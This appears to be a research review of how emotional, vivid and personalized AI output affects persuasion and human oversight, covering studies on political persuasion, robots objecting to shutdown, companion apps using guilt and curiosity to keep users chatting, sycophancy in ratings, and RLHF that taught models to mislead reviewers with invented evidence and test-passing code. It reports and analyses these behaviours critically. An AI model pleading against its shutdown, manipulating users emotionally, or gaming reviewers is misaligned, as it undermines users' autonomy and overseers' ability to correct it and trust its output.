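The AI posts raised slightly more than the human posts overall in both experiments (14.2% of the bonus against 12.7% in the first, and 13.3% against 10.5% in the second). They also contained more emotional and moral language. The emotion may not be the reason they raised more, because the AI posts also had longer words and a more varied vocabulary, and their content was not matched to that of the human posts.

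Earlier studies disagreed. According to Caffier and colleagues, Matz and colleagues (2024) found that people considered AI messages tailored to them more persuasive than generic ones, while Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found no benefit from tailoring political messages. The two groups later debated in print how to measure the effect.

The results may conflict because people can rate a message as persuasive without changing what they think or do, as the vividness experiments of 1988 suggested. That can't be the whole explanation, because in Caffier and colleagues' second experiment tailoring raised donations without raising the AI posts' ratings. A simpler possibility is that the effect is small and many studies miss it. An experiment that showed each person a single message would need about 1,100 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.12.

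### Adapting during a conversation

A conversation lets an AI system respond to what the reader cares about, even without a profile of the reader. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied this with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after chatting with a model that tried to persuade them. The chats lasted nine minutes on average.

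A 200-word message from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved opinions by about 7 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by about 10. The difference was 2.94 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) for GPT-4.5. At least a third of the effect of the GPT-4o conversation remained a month later.

Adaptation may not account for the whole gain, since nine minutes of chat can contain many more arguments than 200 words. A better test would show some participants an equally long conversation that the AI had with someone else.

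Hackenburg and colleagues also tested how much personalization adds to a model's persuasiveness. In some conversations, the model received the participant's initial opinion and reasons. In others, the researchers had trained the model on personal data or used a reward model with access to that data to choose its replies. Personalization moved opinions by a further 0.43 points on average (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. By comparison, a model instructed only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points.

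Models without a profile could still adapt to the participant's replies. The 0.43 points therefore measure only what personal data added to a conversation, not the full value of knowing the reader.

A debate experiment seems to have found a much larger effect. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) assigned 900 people to debate either a human or GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Some opponents had the participant's sociodemographic data. Compared with human debaters, GPT-4 with these data increased the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent afterwards by 81.2% (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%). The paper also reports that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive 64.4% of the time when the AI and human debaters were not equally persuasive, which is the same result converted from odds (1.812 to 1) to a probability.

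But the 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 with human debaters, so it combines the effect of personalization with any advantage GPT-4 has without personal data. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), reports that GPT-4 without the data also did better than humans, but not significantly (p = .31). This does not show that the data made the difference, which would require comparing GPT-4 with and without the data directly.

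Hackenburg and colleagues' estimate of 0.43 points is the better guide for that comparison, because their study compares AI with AI and has a far larger sample. The effect could still be larger in other settings. For example, someone who uses an AI assistant for months gives it far more information than they would in a questionnaire.

The most effective instruction in the political study was to provide facts and evidence, which raised the effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points. Two of the more personal techniques did significantly worse than telling the model to be persuasive: moral reframing, which presents an argument in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the listener's experiences and listens without judging.

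Models that made more factual claims were more persuasive. When instructed to provide information, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A manager who is on guard against remarks about a seven-year-old could still be persuaded by a long list of figures, some of them wrong.

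### Facts, empathy and roleplay

Facts did less well in experiments on attitudes to refugees. Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026), in *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*, had a language model talk to 554 people in the UK and 250 in Kenya. They compared four approaches:

- **Factual correction.** The model answered the participant's concerns about refugees with evidence, such as United Nations statistics.
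- **Interview.** The model asked participants to explain their own values and reasons, and offered no facts or counterarguments.
- **Empathy dialogue.** The model asked participants to consider the fear, loss and uncertainty that refugees face.
- **Roleplay.** The model put participants in a refugee's place, for example at a border crossing, and asked what they thought and felt.

The table shows how many points each group changed on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group that chatted about cats and dogs. "Support" covers willingness to help refugees and a sense of responsibility for them, and "policy" covers agreement with policies that favor them.

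| Approach | UK, support | UK, policy | Kenya, support | Kenya, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correction | 1.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 6.4 |
| Interview | 2.9 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| Empathy dialogue | 3.6 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Roleplay | 9.7 | 5.7 | 12.6 | 6.0 |

Correction had no significant effect in the UK, and the interview had no significant effect on policy views in either country. The other increases were significant, though the empathy dialogue's effect on policy views in the UK was only just significant.

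The results are much stronger for roleplay than for the empathy dialogue. In the UK, roleplay raised support for refugees by almost 9 points more than correction did, while the empathy dialogue did not differ significantly from correction. In Kenya, correction did slightly better than the empathy dialogue on both measures. Bashardoust and colleagues also gave some people a flyer with facts about refugees. Roleplay increased support more than the flyer did, but the empathy dialogue had no significant advantage over it.

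Roleplay also had twelve rounds of conversation, while the other three approaches had six and the chat about pets had four. The effect on support remained after the researchers adjusted for conversation length. However, people may talk longer because a conversation is already influencing them, so conversations of equal length would be a better test.

Participants became more willing to help refugees, but none of the approaches changed their general perceptions of refugees, such as how trustworthy they seemed. Similarly, a manager who imagines life as one of the patients affected by the insulin update might refuse to release it without changing their estimate that it would harm 40 of 10,000 users.

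It is unclear how long the effect lasts. In another experiment with 554 people in the UK, the roleplay group was still more supportive two weeks later (by 5.9 points for support and 9.6 for policy), but neither difference was significant. All of these outcomes are survey answers, and participants who have just spent twelve rounds imagining life as a refugee can probably guess which answers the researchers hope for.

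The two studies don't really contradict each other about facts. In the political experiments, the model could choose any evidence that favored its side, while in the refugee study it had to correct particular misconceptions. Opinions about refugees may also depend less on facts than opinions on many other issues. Roleplay added details about a refugee's life as well as a new perspective, so its large effect didn't come from presentation alone.

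### When the AI appeals for itself

The experiments described so far used AI to argue about topics other than itself. Researchers have also tested how people respond when a machine asks for consideration on its own behalf, mostly by having a robot object to being switched off.

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching...*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 people spend about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. An experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch it off if they liked. For 43 of them, the robot objected, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared. Thirteen of these 43 people left it on, compared with 1 of the 42 whose robot stayed silent. Those who switched it off hesitated for an average of 10.0 seconds after an objection and 4.7 seconds without one.

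Whether the robot had been warm and chatty before it objected to being switched off made no significant difference to whether people left it on. People hesitated longest, for 14.4 seconds, when a previously businesslike robot objected. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the emotional plea clashed with the impression people had formed. Some participants left the robot on because they felt sorry for it, but others wanted to see what it would do next or feared doing something wrong, so a plea can change behavior without arousing much sympathy.

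These participants lost nothing by leaving the robot on, and nobody had told them to switch it off. In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) made the choice harder by telling 106 students in advance to turn a robot off after a task. As each student was about to do so, the robot asked them not to and said it was afraid of the dark. Thirty-five students (33%) did not turn it off, although this count seems to include some who told the experimenter they didn't know what to do. Every student heard the same plea, so we can't tell how many would have left the robot on without it.

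People will also accept a small inconvenience to spare a robot. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* describes an experiment at Radboud University in which participants could either shake a robot or do a boring task. Most were willing to shake a silent robot, but they chose the boring task when the robot made pitiful sounds.

But feeling sorry for a machine does not always stop people from harming it. Horstmann and colleagues describe a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in which participants gave electric shocks to a robot. The participants showed compassion for it, yet all of them went up to the maximum voltage when the experimenter told them to continue. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) had 40 students switch off a robot arm. Of the 20 who saw the arm collapse, 17 described the movement in negative terms, mostly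 as dying. Only 3 of the 20 who saw it fold up slowly described it negatively. The students had already pressed the switch, so their descriptions do not show that anyone would have refused.

People who oversee AI usually work with text rather than a physical robot, but the missing body may not matter much. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, Briggs, Gessell and colleagues had humanoid and non-humanoid robots protest against a command and found no significant difference in how people behaved. Companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, are a closer comparison to text-based oversight.

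In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked how six AI companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user in 1,200 short chats. On five of the apps, 37% of the replies to the goodbye used an emotional tactic to delay the user's departure. The sixth, a wellness app, used none.

The researchers then tested these tactics on 1,161 adults. Each person chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye message, and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

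| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Average number of further messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| A roleplayed grab of the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
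| A plea to stay because the companion needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the friendly goodbye did. But the plea, the most direct appeal to feelings about the AI, had the smallest effect. The most effective reply made people curious and did not mention the companion's feelings. In the researchers' analysis, guilt did not explain the effect of any tactic.

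Some of the extra time may have little to do with emotion, because a complaint or an unfinished thought invites an answer, while a friendly goodbye ends the conversation. A neutral question would have been a better comparison than the goodbye, since it also invites an answer.

Many people who kept chatting seem to have stayed long enough to finish saying goodbye, so their replies don't necessarily show that the companion had persuaded them not to leave. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which the participant had replied to one of the tactics, and in 75% of them the participant said again that they were leaving. About half of those who answered the plea replied politely, and about a fifth objected to it.

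In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating was 70 out of 100 for the plea, 46 for a neutral reply, and 43 for the hint that there was one more thing to say. So people objected least to the hint, the tactic that had held users longest. A company that relies on reviewers' complaints to find manipulative AI output could easily miss this tactic.

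### Could a plea be evidence?

If an AI system had interests, its plea to be left on could be a reason to leave it on. Cummins reports in *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots* that the robot researcher Christoph Bartneck thinks people should ignore such pleas because "the robots of today do not care."

A plea is evidence of interests only if a system with interests is more likely to make it than a system without them. The pleas in the robot experiments are not such evidence, because the researchers wrote them in advance and the robots would have produced them whether or not they had interests. Language models are harder to judge because they learn from human writing, which includes many examples of people begging for their lives, so a model could produce a convincing plea without having any interests.

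Researchers have therefore begun to study models' choices as well as their words, much as others have used trade-offs to study pain in hermit crabs. In one test, a model must choose between a button that relieves its pain and a button that does nothing. In harsher versions, the relief button also deletes the user's files or photos of the user's children. Choosing relief despite this harm would be stronger evidence of pain than only asking for help, though the model might still be imitating how people behave in stories.

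The results are disputed. *The Pain Axis* (2026) argues that language models represent harm to themselves and act on it. It cites a replication whose title, *Steering, not relief-seeking*, gives a different explanation. Steering means directly changing a model's internal activity, which could affect which button the model chooses even if it has no desire for relief. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), which also uses such buttons, argues that models do not report pain states that researchers inject into them.

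The manager with the insulin update can act without settling this. Suppose the AI adds that it will suffer if the manager ignores its advice. Even if that were true, it would not be evidence about whether the new rounding rule sets doses too high, so letting it change the risk estimate would distort the manager's judgment. The claim could be relevant if the manager were deciding whether to shut down the AI system, and the manager would then need to know why the system had made it.

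## Do people who rate AI answers reward emotional presentation?

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) used votes from Chatbot Arena to study whether people favor AI answers with an emotional tone.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, sorted the answers into five classes by tone. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic and cheerful, "neutral" meant calm and factual, and "very negative" meant angry, sarcastic or strongly dismissive. Gemini was instructed to ignore the user's messages and the mood of the topic, so a cheerful answer about a funeral should still count as positive. The table shows how often an answer with the tone on the left beat one with the tone at the top.

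| Tone | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 57% | 78% | 64% | 55% |
| Positive | 60% | 71% | 59% | |
| Neutral | 46% | 64% | | |
| Negative | 35% | | | |

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat both negative and neutral ones, so voters did not simply prefer the more cheerful answer. Chen and colleagues suggest that some users want harsh answers, for example when they ask a chatbot to roast them.

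The sample answers on LMArena's old blog, which carries the same post, suggest another explanation, which is that voters might prefer some "very negative" answers because they are correct. The "very negative" example flatly rejects a nonsensical question about moving Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge, which is the right response. The "negative" example criticizes the wording of the user's riddle and then says that a girl has seven sisters, when the correct answer is one. One example of each class can't show how common this is, but it does show that answers with different tones can also differ in accuracy.

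### Adjusting for length, formatting and the model

Chen and colleagues then added tone and emojis to the regression that LMSYS had used for length and formatting. The regression also estimates each AI model's overall strength. These are the weights with all the features included, and with only tone and emojis:

| Feature | All features | Tone and emojis only |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.238 | |
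| Headers | 0.029 | |
| Lists | 0.020 | |
| Bold type | 0.014 | |
| Emojis | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 0.001 |

Voters still favored positive tones, but length had about eight times the weight of a very positive tone. Emojis made almost no difference.

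These weights are hard to compare with a 64% win rate because LMSYS rescales the features before fitting the model. If it divides each feature by its standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins about 56% of the time.

For tone, the conversion depends on how often the two answers in a vote differ, which Chen and colleagues do not report. Suppose that exactly one answer is very positive in 20% of votes, and exactly one is neutral in 40%. The standard deviations are then √0.2 and √0.4, and the advantage of a very positive answer over a neutral one, in log-odds, is

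0.0285/√0.2 + 0.0258/√0.4 ≈ 0.10

That is a win rate of about 53%. If exactly one answer is very positive in only 5% of votes, the win rate is about 54%. On these assumptions, the adjustment removes most of the raw advantage.

Length and formatting seem to explain little of the drop, since the weights from the version with only tone and emojis also give about 54%. The drop would then come mainly from the fact that models that write enthusiastically tend to win more votes in general. They may win because they are more capable, but also because of their enthusiasm. If a model is enthusiastic in every answer, the regression cannot separate the two and counts the benefit of its tone as part of its overall strength. So 53% could be too low, and 64% is probably too high.

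Chen and colleagues call their analysis observational and warn that positive answers may also be better. Both answers in a vote respond to the same request, so the topic alone can't explain why one wins. But nobody randomly assigned the tones, and a model might sound more cheerful when it has solved a problem than when it has to refuse or guess.

Even if Arena's voters do prefer warmth, that is not necessarily a mistake, because they are judging answers to their own requests, and some of them want encouragement or entertainment. Tone is often part of the quality of creative writing, but not of coding answers. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, reports that creative writing made up about 12% of recent requests and coding about 26%.

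### What happened to the leaderboard

The adjustment for style and tone lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised the rank of Claude 3.7. Some of this movement was probably unrelated to tone. In 2024, when LMSYS adjusted only for length and formatting, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th place and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th.

The site's operators complained that Meta should have made clearer that its Llama model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (Willison, 2025). A company that tunes a model to win votes would probably give it whatever style voters reward. But the drop in rank does not show how much of that style was emotional.

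The site, now called Arena, publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards with and without style control. It is unclear whether style control now includes tone. Chen and colleagues wrote that they would soon control for tone in every category, but the style data that LMArena released in July 2025 cover only formatting and the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). According to Arena's *FAQ*, the rating system uses extra features for style control, but the page doesn't list them.

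Outside researchers could check the effect of tone. The July 2025 release includes 140,000 conversations with their votes, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank* provides the code that computes the rankings, including an extension for extra features. The researchers would have to label the tone of each answer, and their results would still be observational.

### What people choose when the answers match

Bharadwaj and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using matched pairs built with RATE. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs and used the majority choice. Online workers judged the first four features. The researchers judged vagueness themselves because the questions were about language-processing research.

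They then compared people's choices with those of four reward models. On average, people leaned slightly against the five features, while a reward model clearly favored them. The correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model.

The averages combine features with very different results. People chose the longer answer in about 34% of pairs, while the reward models chose it in about 60%. For the answer with more jargon, the figures were about 21% and 48%. Both people and reward models strongly preferred lists.

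Flattery is the closest of the five to an emotional or personal tone. The researchers used opinionated questions, such as whether modern art is just lazy, and had the rewriter make the answers more agreeable. A flattering answer might tell users they are absolutely right and praise their question. People chose the flattering version about 50% of the time. AI judges, general-purpose language models asked to pick the better answer, chose it about 75% to 85% of the time.

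People did not favor flattery on average, although the estimate is imprecise. Only 85 of the flattery pairs had a clear majority, so the 95% interval for the share where the majority chose flattery is roughly 39% to 61%. The three raters of a pair also agreed about as often as they would have by flipping coins. Bharadwaj and colleagues count a unanimous vote as 100% agreement and a two-to-one vote as 67%. With coin flips, a quarter of the votes would be unanimous, so the average would be 75% (slightly less if some votes are ties). The observed average was 74%. Perhaps most raters didn't care about flattery, or perhaps some liked it and others disliked it. Each rater judged at most three pairs per feature, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

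Two differences may explain the apparent conflict between this result and the 64% win rate on Chatbot Arena. First, an answer can be enthusiastic without flattering the user, and agreeing with an opinion changes an answer's content as well as its tone, so some raters may have liked the warmth but objected to the agreement. Second, the online workers had to explain each choice in writing, which may have led them to think more about substance than Arena's voters do.

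Ordinary votes may not show whether raters like a feature in itself, as the results for jargon suggest. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data, when only one answer contained jargon, people chose it 54% of the time. In the matched pairs, raters chose the version with more jargon only 21% of the time. Different people rated the two sets, and the rewriting may have made the jargon unusually heavy. Still, a plausible explanation is that experts and capable models use technical terms more often, so jargon tends to appear in good answers even when readers dislike it. The same could be true of enthusiasm. Only matched pairs that differ solely in emotional tone would show whether the preference on Chatbot Arena remains when everything else is held constant.

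### Vagueness as a stand-in for vividness

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested vagueness rather than vividness, but the two are close to opposites because a vague answer makes broad statements instead of concrete ones. In their example about exercise, the specific answer says that it reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while the vague one says that it helps with weight, supports health and improves well-being.

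The reward models chose the vague version in about 61% of pairs, well above the human rate. They may have rewarded breadth, because the rewriter was told to make vague answers touch on a wider range of topics and sound comprehensive. Vividness also involves more than concreteness, so this result is not clear evidence that reward models undervalue vivid answers.

An answer can also be specific without being vivid. "Reduces visceral fat" is precise, but it doesn't describe a person or a scene. Raters could value that precision and be unmoved by a story like Maria's.

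The human judgments of vagueness came from the researchers, who knew what they were testing, so they may prefer specific answers more strongly than other readers would.

### Can developers repair the reward model?

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with extra training examples. They took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, had GPT-4o add it to the answer that people had rejected, and kept the original preference. To remove a preference for anecdotes in the same way, a developer could add Maria's story to a rejected warning about the insulin app, so that the reward model trains on an example where the answer with a story is rejected.

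They made between 500 and 1,000 such examples for each feature. After training on them, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 32.5% of pairs on average, down from 39.4%. Their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

Most of the improvement came from two features:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
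| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| List formatting | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

For flattery, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, though the change could easily be due to chance. The researchers attribute the increases to overcorrection. Before the repair, the reward models already chose flattering answers less often than people did, and lists about as often, so training them to avoid these features moved them further from human choices.

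A reward model may not be able to achieve a low rate of disagreement with the human majority on flattery. If the majority's choice in a pair is close to random, even a perfect reward model will often disagree with it.

The method pushes the reward model away from a feature whether or not people like that feature. A developer who used it on emotional tone could produce a model that is cold toward frightened patients. It would be better to first use matched pairs to find out which requests lead raters to reward emotion for no good reason, and then make the extra examples only for those requests.

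### How a small preference grows in training

Training can make a language model almost always write enthusiastically, even if raters only mildly prefer enthusiasm. Suppose the model can write each answer in a neutral or an enthusiastic version with the same content. If raters choose the enthusiastic version 64% of the time, a Bradley–Terry reward model that captures this preference exactly will score that version higher by the log-odds, ln(0.64/0.36), or about 0.575.

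Let g be that gap, p₀ the share of enthusiastic answers before training and p the share afterwards. Training that rewards high scores but penalizes drift looks for the p that maximizes

p·g − β·[p·ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

The first term is the reward that the model gains by being enthusiastic. The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its original behavior. Here β is the weight of the penalty, so a smaller β lets the model change more. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the reciprocal, the strength of the optimization, so their β of 10 would be 0.1 here.)

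At the maximum, the slope with respect to p is zero, which gives

p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × e^(g/β)

Training therefore multiplies the odds of an enthusiastic answer by e^(0.575/β). The table shows the resulting share of enthusiastic answers. The last column uses a preference of 53%, the rough estimate for Chatbot Arena after adjustment.

| β | 64% preference, starting at 50% | 64% preference, starting at 5% | 53% preference, starting at 50% |
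|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 9% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 14% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 95% | 48% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 94% | 77% |

If the model starts out equally likely to write either version, a penalty strength (β) of 1 makes it enthusiastic exactly as often as raters prefer enthusiasm. With a β of 0.1, it is enthusiastic more than 99% of the time, although more than a third of the votes favored the neutral version. This happens because the reward model gives the enthusiastic version a slightly higher score every time, and a weak penalty does little to stop the language model from always choosing it.

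The size of the real preference matters a great deal. At a β of 0.1, a preference of 64% makes neutral answers almost disappear, while a preference of 53% leaves nearly a quarter of answers neutral. If raters are indifferent, as they may be to flattery, g is zero and this process has no effect at any β. But if a developer replaced those raters with an AI judge that picks flattery 80% of the time, g would rise to about 1.39. If half the answers were flattering at the start, a β of 0.5 would then make 94% of them flattering. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical model for measuring differences between human and AI judges, and names sentiment as one feature it could include.

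The calculation makes several assumptions. It treats the content of the two versions as equal, but the 64% comes from answers that also differed in quality. It assumes that the preference is the same for every request, though it might be strong in small talk and absent in coding. It assumes that training finds the best possible p, although developers may stop earlier. It also assumes that the reward model copies people's preference exactly, but Bharadwaj and colleagues' results show that a reward model can greatly overstate or understate it.

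Also, β only has meaning relative to the scale of the rewards. If a developer doubles both β and every reward, nothing changes. So we can't tell from β alone how much a company's training will amplify a preference.

Repeated training could make enthusiastic answers even more common. If a developer collects new votes from people with the same taste and trains the model again with a β of 1, the share of enthusiastic answers rises from 64% to 76%. But readers may tire of enthusiasm once every answer has it, and they would then start to vote against it.

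### Winning approval without being right

An early experiment, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), tested whether training on human approval could make answers more convincing without making them more accurate. The researchers trained small language models, of about seven billion parameters, to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. Thirty-five people experienced in reading tasks then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, and ten programming students had ten minutes to judge each program.

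The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, using either a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar answers or one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved, before training | Wrong outputs approved, after training |
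|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. Reviewers' overall error rate also rose. For programming, it went from 31.3% to 45.7%, or 14.4 points. Approvals are all the programs people accept, right or wrong. Errors are the right programs they reject and the wrong programs they accept. If the share of correct programs stayed exactly the same, the increases in approvals and errors add up to twice the rise in accepted wrong programs. That rise is therefore about 14.35 points, which accounts for virtually all the new approvals.

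The programming reviewers accepted more wrong programs without accepting more correct ones. In signal detection terms, their discrimination got worse, which a lower standard alone would not explain. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not putting in less effort.

The trained models persuaded people by means other than emotion. In the question-answering task, they invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and defended wrong answers more consistently. In programming, they wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests that reviewers tended to try. The experiment shows that training can exploit reviewers' weaknesses, but it does not show that vividness is one of them, because the models changed the content of their answers as well as the presentation.

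Wen and colleagues also rewarded models for being correct, to check whether the training method itself was at fault. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The models were small even for their time, and the reviewers worked under tight time limits. On the question-answering task, they used the full three minutes allowed for a passage of about 5,000 tokens. More time, or help checking the evidence, might have reduced the effect.

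Later work with stronger models, such as Hackenburg and colleagues' study of political conversations, also found that persuasiveness can rise while accuracy falls. But that study's participants reported their opinions and did not check the claims for errors, so it doesn't repeat Wen and colleagues' test.

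## Do vivid AI explanations lead reviewers to miss errors?

Suppose the AI system's warning about the insulin app says that the new rule would harm "40 of 10,000 users, or 4%", when the correct figure is 0.4%. A reviewer who is picturing Maria on the kitchen floor might not notice. Wen and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how likely this is, because the training changed the content of the answers as well as their style. Two other experiments isolate the effect of style better by varying the style of an argument or explanation while trying to keep its main point the same. Two more compared AI answers with and without explanations, which matters because a vivid explanation could mislead people simply because it is an explanation.

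### Spotting fallacies in emotional arguments

In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen and colleagues tested whether emotional rewriting makes bad reasoning harder to spot. They took 200 short arguments from a collection based on online teaching materials about logic. Each contained one of five fallacies:

- **Faulty generalization** draws a conclusion about a whole group from a few cases.
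- **False causality** treats one event as the cause of another without evidence.
- **Circular claim** uses the conclusion as its own support.
- **Ad populum** treats a claim as true because many people believe it.
- **Ad hominem** attacks a person instead of the person's argument.

Language models wrote four emotional versions of each argument, adding a mental picture or personal story, or swapping in loaded words. The researchers left out their vivid-language method because it changed the reasoning in about a quarter of test cases.

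Three people judged each of the resulting 1,000 arguments. They picked one of the five fallacies or "none", rated how convincing the argument was, and said which emotion they felt most strongly. They failed to recognize about 9% of the original arguments as fallacious, compared with about 14% of the emotional versions.

They also became worse at naming the fallacy:

| Version | Score for naming the fallacy | Convincingness |
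|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.563 | −0.031 |
| Mental picture | 0.505 | 0.012 |
| Loaded words | 0.473 | −0.072 |
| Personal story | 0.468 | 0.096 |

Convincingness is in standard deviations from each rater's own average. The naming score is the macro F1, which is calculated for each fallacy and then averaged:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For circular claims, for example, P is the share of arguments labeled circular that really are circular, and R is the share of circular arguments that people labeled circular. The score was 14.5% lower across all the emotional versions than for the originals.

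Chen and colleagues do not report a significance test for either drop. If we treat the 1,000 labels as independent, the fall from 91% to 86% is not quite statistically significant (p ≈ .06). But the labels are not fully independent, because each original has four rewrites and the same three people judged a batch of 50 arguments.

The two measures also capture different mistakes. Even if every extra "none" had replaced a correct label, the naming score would have fallen by only roughly 7%. So more than half of the drop seems to come from people who still saw a fallacy but named the wrong one. Naming the wrong fallacy matters less for a reviewer who only has to reject a faulty output than for one who has to explain the fault.

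Some of those wrong names may not be mistakes. One original argument is that paranormal activity is real because the speaker has experienced what can only be described as paranormal activity, which is circular. The rewritten version adds that the speaker and some friends explored a reportedly haunted hotel and "captured some compelling evidence". The argument now includes evidence, though only from one visit, so "faulty generalization" is also a reasonable label. In a smaller check, student annotators judged that added stories preserved the reasoning 94% of the time, but a story can preserve the original reasoning and still introduce a new fallacy.

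### Missing an error without feeling persuaded

People missed more fallacies in the emotional versions but rated them only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing than the originals. This seems odd, since someone who overlooks the flaw in an argument should find the argument more convincing.

Average convincingness barely changes when rewriting leads people to miss a few more fallacies, because most arguments are unaffected. People rated arguments they considered free of fallacies about one standard deviation more convincing than the rest. If rewriting leads people to overlook the fallacy in 5 more arguments out of 100, and nothing else changes, average convincingness rises by about 0.05 standard deviations, which is close to what Chen and colleagues found.

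The arguments were also so poor that people gave most of them the lowest possible rating. An argument could therefore become somewhat more persuasive and still get the lowest rating.

The results for loaded words need a different explanation. People rated these arguments slightly less convincing than the originals, yet named their fallacies less accurately. This may be because judging whether an argument is convincing is a different task from finding its flaw. A reader can dislike an argument for its loaded language or obviously false conclusion without working out which step fails. Chen and colleagues suggest that loaded words are spread throughout an argument and make the flaw harder to locate, whereas a mental picture or a story leaves the original sentences intact. But stories lowered accuracy just as much, so this can't be the whole explanation.

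A company that asks reviewers whether vivid text sways them could therefore get a reassuring answer while the reviewers miss more errors. It would learn more by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

The reader's emotion may matter too. The naming score was 0.528 when people felt enjoyment, 0.437 when they felt nothing in particular, 0.337 when they felt sad and 0.283 when they felt afraid. Maria's story would presumably make a reviewer sad or afraid. However, people reported their own emotions, and missing the flaw could have caused the emotion, since someone who overlooks the flaw in an argument about a coming disaster has more reason to be afraid.

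Every argument in the experiment was fallacious, so the results can't show whether emotional wording made people worse at telling good arguments from bad ones or just more willing to accept any argument. The mislabeled fallacies are some evidence of confusion, since leniency wouldn't make someone call a circular argument a personal attack.

### Persuasive explanations of predictions

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) included both right and wrong AI outputs in a study of 320 people. Half predicted whether a student would pass a class, using facts such as study time and absences. The other half predicted whether a person earned more than $108,000 a year, using facts such as age, education and occupation.

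Everyone also saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Some people saw only the prediction. Others also saw one of three explanations:

- **Neutral.** The researchers simply asked the model to explain its prediction.
- **Persuasive.** They asked it to use a persuasive style.
- **Extreme.** They asked for a style of "propaganda and logical fallacies".

One of the extreme explanations describes a 28-year-old manager as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph". The neutral explanation for the same woman is a numbered list of factors such as her occupation and investment income.

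Each person made six practice predictions and 20 real ones, and learned after each whether the choice had been right.

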